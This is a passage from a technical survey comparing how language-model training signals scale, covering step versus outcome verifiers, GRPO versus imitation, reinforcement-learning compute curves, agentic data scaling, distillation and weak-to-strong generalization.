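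| Training | How it chose among 96 answers | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the outcome verifier | Outcome verifier | 12.7% | 3.4% |
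| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the step verifier | Step verifier | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two verifiers gave nearly equal results. One reason is that the outcome verifier had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 percent. The team suspects that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer. The step verifier also started from the outcome verifier's parameters, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a small number of step labels to many outcome labels. Only one model size was tested, so the results don't give a scaling slope for either verifier.

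Step labels had a clearer advantage on the harder problems in MATH. In 2023, an OpenAI team collected 800,000 step labels and found that they worked significantly better than outcome labels. The resulting system solved 78 percent of a representative subset of the test problems.

Theory suggests that the exponent in the number of examples need not differ. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, assume that a solution's total reward is the sum of rewards for its steps. A learner can then look for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. For a solution of H steps, the error in estimating a policy's reward is at most of order

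H^(3/2)·√(C/n)

where n is the number of solutions and the formula leaves out a logarithmic term. C measures how well the data cover what the new policy will do. Any method that works with step rewards can use these estimates instead, with a loss that grows only polynomially with H. At a fixed length, that changes the offset but not the exponent. The offset could still be large, since cancelling a factor of H^(3/2) in the error takes H³ times as many examples, or 1,000 times as many for ten steps.

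The dependence on length can be much stronger than it looks, because C can also grow with length. C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy reaches a given situation and takes a given step there, and how often the policy that produced the data did so. For a language model, the situation includes all the text so far. If the old policy gets each step right 90 percent of the time and the new one always does, C is 1/0.9^H, which is about 3 for ten steps but nearly 38,000 for 100. Standard guarantees for step labels use the same ratio, so the result of Jia and colleagues still holds, but neither guarantee is very useful when C is this large.

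Outcome labels are particularly weak on long problems. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that they show whether a step was right only through that step's effect on the distribution of outcomes. The table shows the average number of attempts a model needs to get one correct answer if any wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

| Steps in the solution | 90% of steps correct | 99% of steps correct |
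|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 37,649 | 2.7 |

Nearly all of the weaker model's outcome labels on the long problem are "incorrect", and they don't show where the mistake was. Step labels, however, are useful from the first attempt. If larger models make fewer mistakes per step, step labels would have a large advantage for small models that shrinks as models grow, so outcome labels would have the steeper curve in the middle of the range.

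Results from a small and a large model fit this pattern. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning with step rewards reached 63.7 percent accuracy, compared with 53.8 percent for outcome rewards. Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference at 70 billion parameters. However, the studies used different training methods and step labels. Palandye and colleagues rewarded steps whose calculations matched those in the written solutions, so their step rewards also contained some of the information in a demonstration.

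Step rewards also had uneven effects at that size. A model trained with a reward weighted 10 percent on steps and 90 percent on the outcome reached 49.3 percent accuracy, less than the model trained on outcomes alone. On 45 questions, the model trained only on step rewards wrote logically sound reasoning 22 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model trained on outcome rewards. Rewarding each correct calculation seems to have encouraged long solutions with repeated or contradictory steps.

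A verifier that reasons before giving its verdict may need fewer step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a lower bound on how much information about the steps such a verifier's reasoning must contain. The bound equals the initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus the uncertainty due to the verifier's errors, minus the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when every step label is known. Suppose correct and incorrect outcomes are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the verifier is wrong 10 percent of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. If the steps fully determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about them. If knowing the steps still leaves half a bit of uncertainty, the bound falls to 0.03 bits. Outcome labels should therefore substitute for step labels better in arithmetic than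 in tasks where a good process often has a bad result.

Several studies have measured how step-level verifiers improve with scale. A common measure is the *ProcessBench* score, which combines how often a verifier finds the first mistake in a flawed solution with how often it accepts a correct one. In *R-PRM* (2025), the score rose from 52.6 with 12,800 training examples to 65.2 with 285,000, or about 2.8 points per doubling. In *GenPRM* (2025), it rose from 57.3 to 75.2 as model size increased from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but gained little more at 32 billion. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) also found diminishing gains in accuracy as models grew.

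The source of the examples also affects the curve. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reports a score of 65.2 with 350,000 examples. Adding 50,000 examples based on a weaker model's solutions raised the score to 69.5, but adding 150,000 more from the same source lowered it to 68.75. None of these curves has a matching curve for outcome labels, so they can't show which kind of label has the steeper slope.

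*ToolComp* (2025) has a more suitable design. It trains step and outcome verifiers on 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of a dataset and compares how well they pick the best of 30 attempts at tasks that require software tools. But a tenfold range is too narrow to detect a modest difference in exponents. The error bars also cover only the random choice of attempts, not differences between training runs.

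Step labels are most informative on long problems, but longer reasoning may also reverse their advantage. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that the risk of error in step-level verifiers grows with the length of the reasoning, and that step labels become less reliable across a wide range of subjects. If a verifier judges each step correctly 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it judges all the steps of a 100-step solution correctly only 37 percent of the time.

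## Reinforcement learning compared with imitation as models and data grow

Scores on a model's attempts can train the model that wrote them, as well as a verifier. Reinforcement learning with checked answers does this on problems where a program can recognise a correct answer, such as maths problems with a known result. The best-known algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 reasoning model. It repeats four steps:

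1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative one, within limits that keep each change small.

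If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts includes both correct and wrong answers is

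1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) uses this formula to explain why reinforcement learning often fails on hard problems. The table shows how often a group is mixed in this way.

| Success rate on the problem | Mixed groups, 16 attempts | Mixed groups, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 12% |
| 1% | 15% | 72% |
| 10% | 81% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 15% | 72% |

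With 16 attempts per group, at least half of the groups contain both successes and failures when the success rate is between about 4 and 96 percent. Chen, Gao and Wu estimate that a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts may need groups of 10,000 or more attempts to get a stable signal.

The amount of signal therefore depends on the model. On a fixed set of hard problems, a small model gets almost none, a larger one learns from most of the problems, and a very strong one again gets almost none because it solves nearly all of them. As models get larger, the gains from reinforcement learning should start close to zero, grow quickly and then level off, as the earlier calculation of bits per reward also suggests. Imitation has no such threshold, because a model can learn from a written solution it could never have produced. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026),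 a survey, calls imitation essential when a model cannot produce enough correct attempts efficiently.

The position of the steep part of the curve depends on the problems as well as the model, so easier problems would move it towards smaller models. Average accuracy alone doesn't determine this position. A model that solves every problem one time in ten gets a signal from 81 percent of its groups of 16, while a model with the same average accuracy that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest gets no signal.

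The training recipe also affects how much reinforcement learning helps. Chen, Gao and Wu tested a Qwen model with half a billion parameters that initially solved 2.6 percent of a set of combinatorics and probability problems. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 3.5 percent. Imitating one solution to each of 32,000 problems and then applying GRPO raised it to 5.6 percent. Their own method raised it to 14.2 percent. They had the model imitate several solutions to each of about 4,700 problems, moved a problem to reinforcement learning only once the model solved it at least 5 percent of the time, and increased the number of attempts when training failed. They changed several things at once and tested a single model size, so the experiment doesn't measure a slope. But a scaling study with the usual recipe would have found almost no benefit at this size, which would make the curve look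 steeper at larger sizes.

### Four vision-language models

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared imitation and reinforcement learning on four Qwen models, from two generations, that take both images and text. They drew the training problems for both methods from the same source, using about 50,000 with written reasoning for imitation and about 30,000 with only the final answer for reinforcement learning. Besides GRPO, they tested DAPO, a variant that replaces problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. The table shows average scores on four tests of visual maths.

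| Model | Before training | Imitation | GRPO | DAPO | Imitation, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 55.2 |

Imitation beat GRPO by about 2 points on the three weaker models but trailed it by 0.6 on the strongest. Against DAPO, imitation led by 2.0 points on the weakest model and trailed by 2.4 on the strongest. Yu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning scales better, with larger gains on stronger models. They attribute this to weak models' lack of mixed groups, which are sets of sampled answers to the same problem that include both correct and incorrect ones.

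The gains don't quite fit that description. GRPO added 1.1, 6.6, 6.3 and 5.3 points to the four models, in table order, and DAPO added 0.7, 7.9, 8.2 and 7.1. Both methods added less to the strongest model than to the one before it. Reinforcement learning overtook imitation because imitation's gain fell further, from 8.1 points to 4.7. A lack of mixed groups could explain reinforcement learning's poor results on the weakest model, but it can't explain why imitation helped the strongest model less.

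Imitation may have lost its lead with the strongest model because of where the written reasoning came from. Yu and colleagues took it from correct answers by two Qwen2.5-VL models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The three weaker models were therefore imitating stronger ones, while the strongest was partly imitating itself and probably had less to gain. Imitation might have stayed ahead if the strongest model had had a better teacher.

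The models in the table are also in order of their scores before training, not their size, with the newer generation's 3-billion-parameter model above the older 7-billion one. In the older generation, going from 2 to 7 billion parameters raised the imitation score by 14.7 points and the GRPO score by 14.3, so the slopes in model size were nearly equal. In the newer generation, going from 3 to 7 billion raised the imitation score by 4.0 points and the GRPO score by 6.4. The pattern is the same in log-odds. Each generation has only two sizes, so the evidence for a steeper GRPO slope comes from one pair of models, and the scores have no error bars.

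Yu and colleagues also varied the amount of data. Imitation was ahead with 1,000 to 5,000 examples, and imitation with 2,000 examples roughly matched GRPO with 20,000. Between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, GRPO kept improving while imitation levelled off or got slightly worse. Curves that approach and cross like this would normally suggest different slopes.

However, differences in training settings could have held GRPO back on small datasets. Imitation used three passes through the data in batches of 128, while GRPO used two passes in batches of 512 and a learning rate ten times lower. If these settings also applied to the smallest datasets, 1,000 examples gave imitation about 23 batches and GRPO about 4. More passes might have helped GRPO considerably. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that GRPO worked about as well on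 a small set of maths problems repeated up to 25 times as on the same total number of different problems. At 100 repetitions, the model overfitted.

An imitation example includes a complete solution, while a reinforcement learning example includes only the answer, so the tenfold difference in examples is not a tenfold difference in labelling effort. But reinforcement learning needs far more computation per example, because the model has to write many attempts.

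The comparison also depends on how performance is measured. When Yu and colleagues trained the strongest model with GRPO on 5,000 or 10,000 examples, the reward on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on the test problems rose, levelled off and then fell. They call these rewards deceptive. Since a program checked the answers, the model probably overfitted to the training problems rather than learning to exploit a judge's mistakes. Imitation before GRPO reduced the effect. A scaling curve drawn from training rewards would have shown steady improvement, so a comparison with imitation has to use problems that neither method trained on.

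### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, followed models through long training runs and fitted a sigmoid that separates the slope from the ceiling:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate, the average share of attempts that are correct, after C GPU-hours of training. R_0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling on the pass rate. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the curve.

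If f is the fraction of the gain already made, the formula becomes f/(1 − f) = (C/C_mid)^B, so B is the slope of the log-odds of f against the logarithm of computation. A model with B = 1 has made 9 percent of its gain at a tenth of C_mid and 91 percent at ten times C_mid. With B = 2, those figures are 1 and 99 percent, so with a larger B the gain starts later and finishes earlier. Far above C_mid, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power law, C^(−B).

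Most of the fitted values of B lie between 1.6 and 2.5. They are not comparable to the pretraining exponents of 0.05 to 0.15, because C includes only the reinforcement learning compute in a single run, during which a model of fixed size approaches its own performance ceiling.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most runs started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to imitate written reasoning. They trained it on about 52,000 maths problems and tested it on 1,000 others. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half and put the ceiling at 64.5 percent, while a power law fitted to the same data put it at 100 percent.

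| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| 8 attempts per problem instead of 16 | 2,542 | 2.44 | 58.5% |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |
| Maths and code together, tested on maths | 2,896 | 2.05 | 59.5% |
| Maths and code together, tested on code | 1,675 | 1.09 | 61.5% |

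Longer answers and larger batches slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling, so both would have looked like poor choices in a short experiment. The larger model had a ceiling 10 points higher and passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning computation, even though its B was lower. The last two rows describe the same run with the same kind of reward, yet B was almost twice as high for maths as for code. As in earlier work on data scaling, the task had a large effect on the slope.

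The algorithm affected both the ceiling, A, and efficiency, meaning B and C_mid. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 52 to 61 percent, and replacing DAPO's loss function with either of two newer ones also raised it. Changing how the algorithm averaged the loss over tokens or scaled the advantages mostly affected efficiency. Khatri and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of a method that trained on more recent attempts. They write in the main text that it improved B and left A similar, but in an appendix that it also changed A.

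They then combined the best choices and reversed them one at a time. The ceilings now stayed within 2 points of each other, about the margin of error they estimated from three repeated runs. The runs differed mainly in efficiency. With a shared ceiling, B was 2.01 for the new loss and 1.77 for DAPO's. So the same change in algorithm can look like a higher ceiling in one recipe and a steeper slope in another.

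These values of B are fairly uncertain. Khatri and colleagues give no margin of error for B, because it depends on the fitted ceiling. They consider the curves for 8, 16, 24 and 32 attempts per problem essentially the same, but the fitted B ranges from 1.92 to 2.44. For the longest run, B was 1.56 or 1.70 depending on which part of the run they fitted. A difference in B of 0.2 or 0.3 between two training signals would therefore mean little without repeated runs.

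All these runs rewarded correct answers and penalized wrong ones. The study varied the algorithms but not the form of supervision, and it has no scaling curve for imitation, so it cannot show whether reinforcement learning has the steeper slope. It does help gauge the size of the gap that Yu and colleagues found between imitation and reinforcement learning. Their largest gap was 2.4 points, while a change in numerical precision moved the ceiling in this study by 9 points.

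### Larger models and the failure rate

Tan and colleagues looked at how the slope depends on model size. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 maths problems, and tested them on 500 others. Within a run, the failure rate L followed a power law in training computation C:

log L = −k(N)·log C + E(N)

The exponent k depended on the number of parameters, N:

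k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0/N)

K_max is the upper limit on the exponent, and N_0 is the model size at which the exponent reaches half that limit. For models without prior instruction training, the fit gave K_max = 0.135 and N_0 = 13.1 billion parameters. A fit to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the results at 72 billion well, and Llama 3 models followed the same formula with different constants.

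In this study, larger models start out better and also improve faster, but much of the difference in speed comes from the choice of measure. If a model's log-odds of success rise by b for every unit of log C, its failure rate falls with an exponent k = p·b, where p is its current accuracy. Two models with the same b can therefore have very different values of k simply because one is more accurate. The table gives k from the fitted formula for four model sizes, along with a rough estimate of b, calculated by dividing k by each model's accuracy after training.

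| Parameters | k | Fewer failures after ten times the computation | Accuracy after training | k divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 7% | 0.07 |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 34% | 0.14 |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 54% | 0.18 |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 61% | 0.19 |

From the smallest model to the largest, k rises 23-fold but the estimate of b rises less than threefold. Most of the rise in b happens below 7 billion parameters, as expected if small models rarely produce mixed groups. The measure also helps explain why k levels off, since accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. Tan and colleagues attribute the levelling to diminishing returns from model size, but the evidence beyond 32 billion parameters comes from only one model size per family.

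The power law may also describe only part of each run. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve with a separate floor for each model size, which also fits well. This curve is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, so k would then estimate the slope of the steepest part.

Every run used GRPO, so these results don't show how imitation compares. Matched imitation runs might have shown the same increase in k, since accuracy affects the failure rate under any training signal. The slopes also held only for maths. Performance on code and science problems hardly changed as training continued, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

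### Straight lines and S-shaped curves

Some developers fit a straight line instead of a sigmoid, which assumes that each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both curves on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy on maths and another on maths and code, fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, and continued training to step 350, almost twice the computation. Up to step 200, the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the maths model stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on both subjects levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions were reliable for maths tests but less so for code and planning.

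The two curves look alike because a sigmoid is almost straight around its midpoint. Cheng and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which training shifts probability towards valid strategies. They calculate that either formula stays within 1 percent of the true curve as long as the probability of choosing a valid strategy changes by no more than 30 percentage points.

A straight line therefore can't separate the sigmoid's steepness, B, from its ceiling, A. At the midpoint of the sigmoid, accuracy rises by (A − R_0)·B/4 per unit of log C, which depends on both. Suppose one training signal can add 40 points in total with B = 1, and another can add 20 points with B = 2. Near their midpoints, both gain about 7 points per doubling of computation. An experiment that ends there will show equal slopes, even though the first signal can still add 20 points and the second only 10.

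The number of attempts allowed in the test can change whether the curve rises or falls. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning often raised the share of problems a model solved in one attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. The trained Qwen model tended to use fewer strategies, and the average number of different strategies in 16 answers to a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the model rarely solved before training, both shares rose, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent for one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent for 1,024 attempts.

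Cheng and colleagues also trained the Qwen model and a Gemma model to imitate 40,000 maths solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Imitation harmed performance outside maths more broadly than reinforcement learning did, especially for Gemma, whose own answers probably resembled the demonstrations less. However, they report imitation results for a single training setting rather than a scaling curve, so the two methods can be compared on level of performance but not on slope.

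### Environments, tasks and attempts

The slope also depends on what counts as data. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. They separately varied the number of training environments, different tasks, and attempts at each task. They measured error as −log of the success rate. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solved maths problems with a Python tool, they fitted the following exponents over a 32-fold range.

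| What increases | Exponent | Fall in that part of the error after one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 tested combinations of model, algorithm and task type. Extra attempts also use more computation, and correcting for that lowered their exponent to 0.07 or 0.08. The exponent for model size was 0.30. In the maths experiments, a new environment meant a change in how the tools worked. In other types of task, it could also mean a new website, app or code repository, and these had the highest exponent, 0.44.

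The exponent can thus vary fourfold under one kind of supervision, depending on what the researchers increase. This makes it easy to compare reinforcement learning and imitation unfairly. A developer who collects more demonstrations usually adds new tasks at the same time, whereas one who scales up reinforcement learning may only add attempts at old tasks. Imitation could then appear to have the steeper slope only because its data are more varied. The sweeps used only reinforcement learning, so they provide no corresponding exponents for demonstrations.

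He and colleagues compared a sparse reward, which judged only the outcome, with a dense reward, which added at least three checkable signals during each attempt. Dense rewards had the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by 1.4 to 2.1, and left the exponents for environments and tasks unchanged. This offset is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theory that step labels need not improve the exponent. If the multiplier grew with the number of attempts, the slope would also change, but only slightly. A rise from 1.4 to 2.1 across the 32-fold range would increase the exponent for attempts from 0.11 to about 0.12, which is within its margin of error.

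## Labels produced by other models

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Some of the demonstrations in the experiments above came from larger models. A teacher can label far more data than people can, so it would be useful to know whether its labels make a student improve faster with scale or only raise its starting performance.

### The best possible teacher

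As already noted, Ildiz and colleagues proved that even ideal teacher labels leave the exponent in data unchanged. Their theorem concerns linear regression with more features than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data exactly, and the learner picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. On average, it recovers only a share u of each feature's true weight:

u_i = λ_i / (λ_i + τ)

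Here, λ_i is the variance of feature i, and τ is set so that the shares add up to the number of examples, n. The learner recovers strong features almost completely and weak ones hardly at all.

A teacher that knows the true weights can correct for this by exaggerating the strong features in its labels. It should also play down the weak ones, because the learner mostly attributes their effects to other features, where they act like noise. Let Ω be the sum of the squared shares divided by n. The best teacher multiplies the true weight of a feature by

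u / [u² + (1 − u)²·Ω/(1 − Ω)]

which is above 1 when u is greater than Ω. The team illustrated this with 500 features, 200 examples and λ_i = i^(−2). Their formulas give the following values.

| Feature | Share the learner recovers | Weight in the best teacher's labels, relative to the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 91% | 1.08 |
| 100th | 72% | 1.12 |
| 200th | 39% | 0.52 |
| 400th | 14% | 0.11 |

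The best teacher amplifies roughly the first 125 features and shrinks the others. If it can only keep or drop features, it should keep about the first 200. Such a teacher is weaker than its student in that it uses fewer features, yet its labels are better for training the student than the true ones.

These cut-offs grow in proportion to the number of examples, n, so the student still learns about n features and misses the rest. In the illustrated case, missing feature i adds i^(−1.5) to the error, and the missed features together add an error of order n^(−0.5). With unlimited features, ten times as much data therefore cuts the error by about 68 percent with either kind of label, so the teacher shifts the error curve on a log-log plot without changing its slope.

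The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, a student trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and label noise that is negligible or shrinks as the data grow. If there are more examples than features, no teacher's labels can be better than the true labels. Real teachers are also trained without access to the true weights. When Ildiz and colleagues trained an image classifier on labels from much smaller networks, it outperformed those networks but did worse than when trained on true labels.

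### Theories in which the exponent changes

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that regularisation changes the result. They compare the student with its teacher, which learned from n noisy true labels. A teacher that effectively fits k features has an error of about k/n from the noise, plus the error from the features it misses, which is k^(−2) for one choice of their constants.

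The best choice is then k = n^(1/3), which gives an error of order n^(−2/3). A teacher with too little regularisation might fit n^(2/3) features, so its error falls only as n^(−1/3). A well-regularised student trained on this teacher's labels can filter out most of the noise the teacher fitted, so its error falls as n^(−2/3). The table leaves out constants.

| True labels | Teacher's error | Student's error |
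|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A student model trained on labels from a poorly regularised teacher can have twice the teacher's scaling exponent. In the most extreme case, the teacher's error doesn't fall at all as data increase, yet the student still attains the best possible exponent. Better regularisation would have given the teacher the same exponent without a student. Wu and colleagues prove that the best exponent for a student trained only on teacher labels equals the best exponent for a model trained on true labels, so adding a student doesn't improve the slope if the original model is properly tuned.

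A teacher can also be weak because it is small. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study a teacher network of limited width and a student of unlimited width. For simple target functions, the student's error is of the order of the square of the teacher's, provided training stops at the right time. A teacher error of 0.1 becomes a student error of about 0.01, and the student's error falls with the teacher's width at twice the teacher's exponent. They also prove that no stopping time can do better than the square. If training continues too long, the student learns the teacher's mistakes and has the same error. For more complicated targets, different parts of the function need different stopping times, and the improvement can be smaller.

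This steeper curve doesn't make the teacher's labels better than true ones either. A student of unlimited width trained on true labels in this setting would eventually have no error. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) studies a different benefit, training speed, and finds that a student converges faster when its teacher cuts off a heavy tail of weak features.

### Distillation during pretraining

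The largest controlled experiment on language models is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. The team, mostly at Apple, used teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. Each student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. The team found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss, L_T. They fitted the student's loss with

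L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T/(d·L_ord))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the student's size, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and L_ord is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on D tokens. The factor in square brackets depends on how strong the teacher is relative to the student. It allows for the capacity gap, the finding that a teacher can become so much better than its student that further improvement makes the student worse.

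The fitted exponents are larger for distillation than for ordinary training, but they describe how fast the loss approaches different floors. The floor is the teacher's loss for distillation and the irreducible loss of the text for ordinary training. When a single term dominates the last bracket, the exponent is αγ for model size and βγ for data. These are 0.25 and 0.49 for distillation, compared with 0.18 and 0.19 for ordinary training. More data also lower L_ord, which changes the factor in square brackets. For a student with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the fitted data term B/D^β is only 0.007, while the size term A/N^α is 2.9. Almost all the benefit of more data therefore comes through L_ord, and the exponent of 0.49 is a poor guide to the student's actual curve.

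Calculating the losses themselves is more useful, so the next table does this for a student with one billion parameters, using the team's fitted constants. A teacher trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need about 2.4 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2, and about 7.8 billion to reach 2.0.

| Student's training tokens | Ordinary training | Teacher with loss 2.2 | Teacher with loss 2.0 |
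|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.32 | 2.28 |
| 100 billion | 2.24 | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| 500 billion | 2.16 | 2.22 | 2.15 |

With either teacher, the student initially has a lower loss than it would with ordinary training, but the gap shrinks as the amount of data grows. The weaker teacher's advantage disappears by 100 billion tokens, and the stronger teacher's nearly disappears by 500 billion. Over this range, loss therefore falls less steeply with more data under distillation than under ordinary training. With unlimited data, the best teacher for a given student gives about the same loss as ordinary training, and any other teacher gives a higher loss.

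Distillation saves computation only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, and the student's budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. A developer who needs only one model and has no teacher is better off training it directly.

In these experiments, some students larger than their teachers reached a lower loss than the teachers did, but only with limited data. With enough tokens, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's, because a larger network can represent everything the teacher does, including its mistakes. Oliveira and Paquette's theory shows the same pattern. The fitted formula can't reproduce it because it adds only positive terms to L_T, so it can't predict how far a student will surpass a weaker teacher.

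Teacher quality matters most when the student relies heavily on the teacher. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), giving heavy weight to a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters made the student's predictions worse, while teachers with 3.8 and 8 billion parameters improved them. Most of the students that improved also became less confident, which suggests that the teachers' probabilities corrected overconfident mistakes.

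### Weak teachers and strong students

Interest in students that outperform their teachers grew after Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the problem as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The OpenAI team trained a small model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The models were from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining computation. The team measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

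(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

The performance gap is the difference between the model that supplies the labels and a model of the student's size trained on true labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of this gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a loss term that rewarded confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80 percent.

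With the same teacher, larger students recovered a larger share of the gap on language tasks but a smaller share on chess puzzles. In reward modelling, where the models learned which of two chatbot answers people preferred, students recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

Weak labels can give a shallower curve than true labels even when the share of the gap they recover rises with student size. Suppose the teacher is 60 percent accurate, and a larger student raises accuracy with true labels from 70 to 80 percent. If weak labels recover half of the gap between teacher and student at both sizes, accuracy rises only from 65 to 70 percent. The share would have to rise from 50 to 75 percent to match the 10-point gain from true labels. The falling shares on chess puzzles therefore suggest a shallower curve with weak labels, while the language results are consistent with either a shallower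 or a steeper one.

These models may also have had an easier task than future ones will. They were trained on a lot of human text about the relevant subjects, so the weak labels only had to bring out what they had already learned. A student model that has learned more than people have written down might not have that advantage.

### On-policy distillation

In the experiments described so far, teachers labelled a fixed set of texts. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token of it. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 20 percent and the student gives it 10 percent, the reward is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. The student learns from its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, but gets a signal at every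 token, as in imitation.

*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested all 25 teacher-student pairings of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The teachers were these models after reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH problems. The students were the same models after brief instruction tuning but before reinforcement learning.

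Early in every run, accuracy on the test problems rose roughly linearly with d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student and its starting point. This is because a small change in the parameters changes accuracy in proportion to its size and the divergence in proportion to its size squared, which makes accuracy linear in d. Later in training, accuracy levelled off in some runs and fell in others. The linear relationship describes progress within a run, so it isn't a scaling law in model size or data.

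Whenever the teacher was smaller than its student, the student's best accuracy was higher than the teacher's. A large student can be better than a small teacher before learning anything from it, so this result doesn't by itself show that the teacher helped. The smallest teacher scored 39.8 percent, while the 14-billion-parameter student started at about 72 percent and reached 77.7 percent with that teacher's labels. With labels from a teacher of its own size, the student reached 87.3 percent. The smallest teacher therefore produced a bit more than a third of the improvement that the same-size teacher did.

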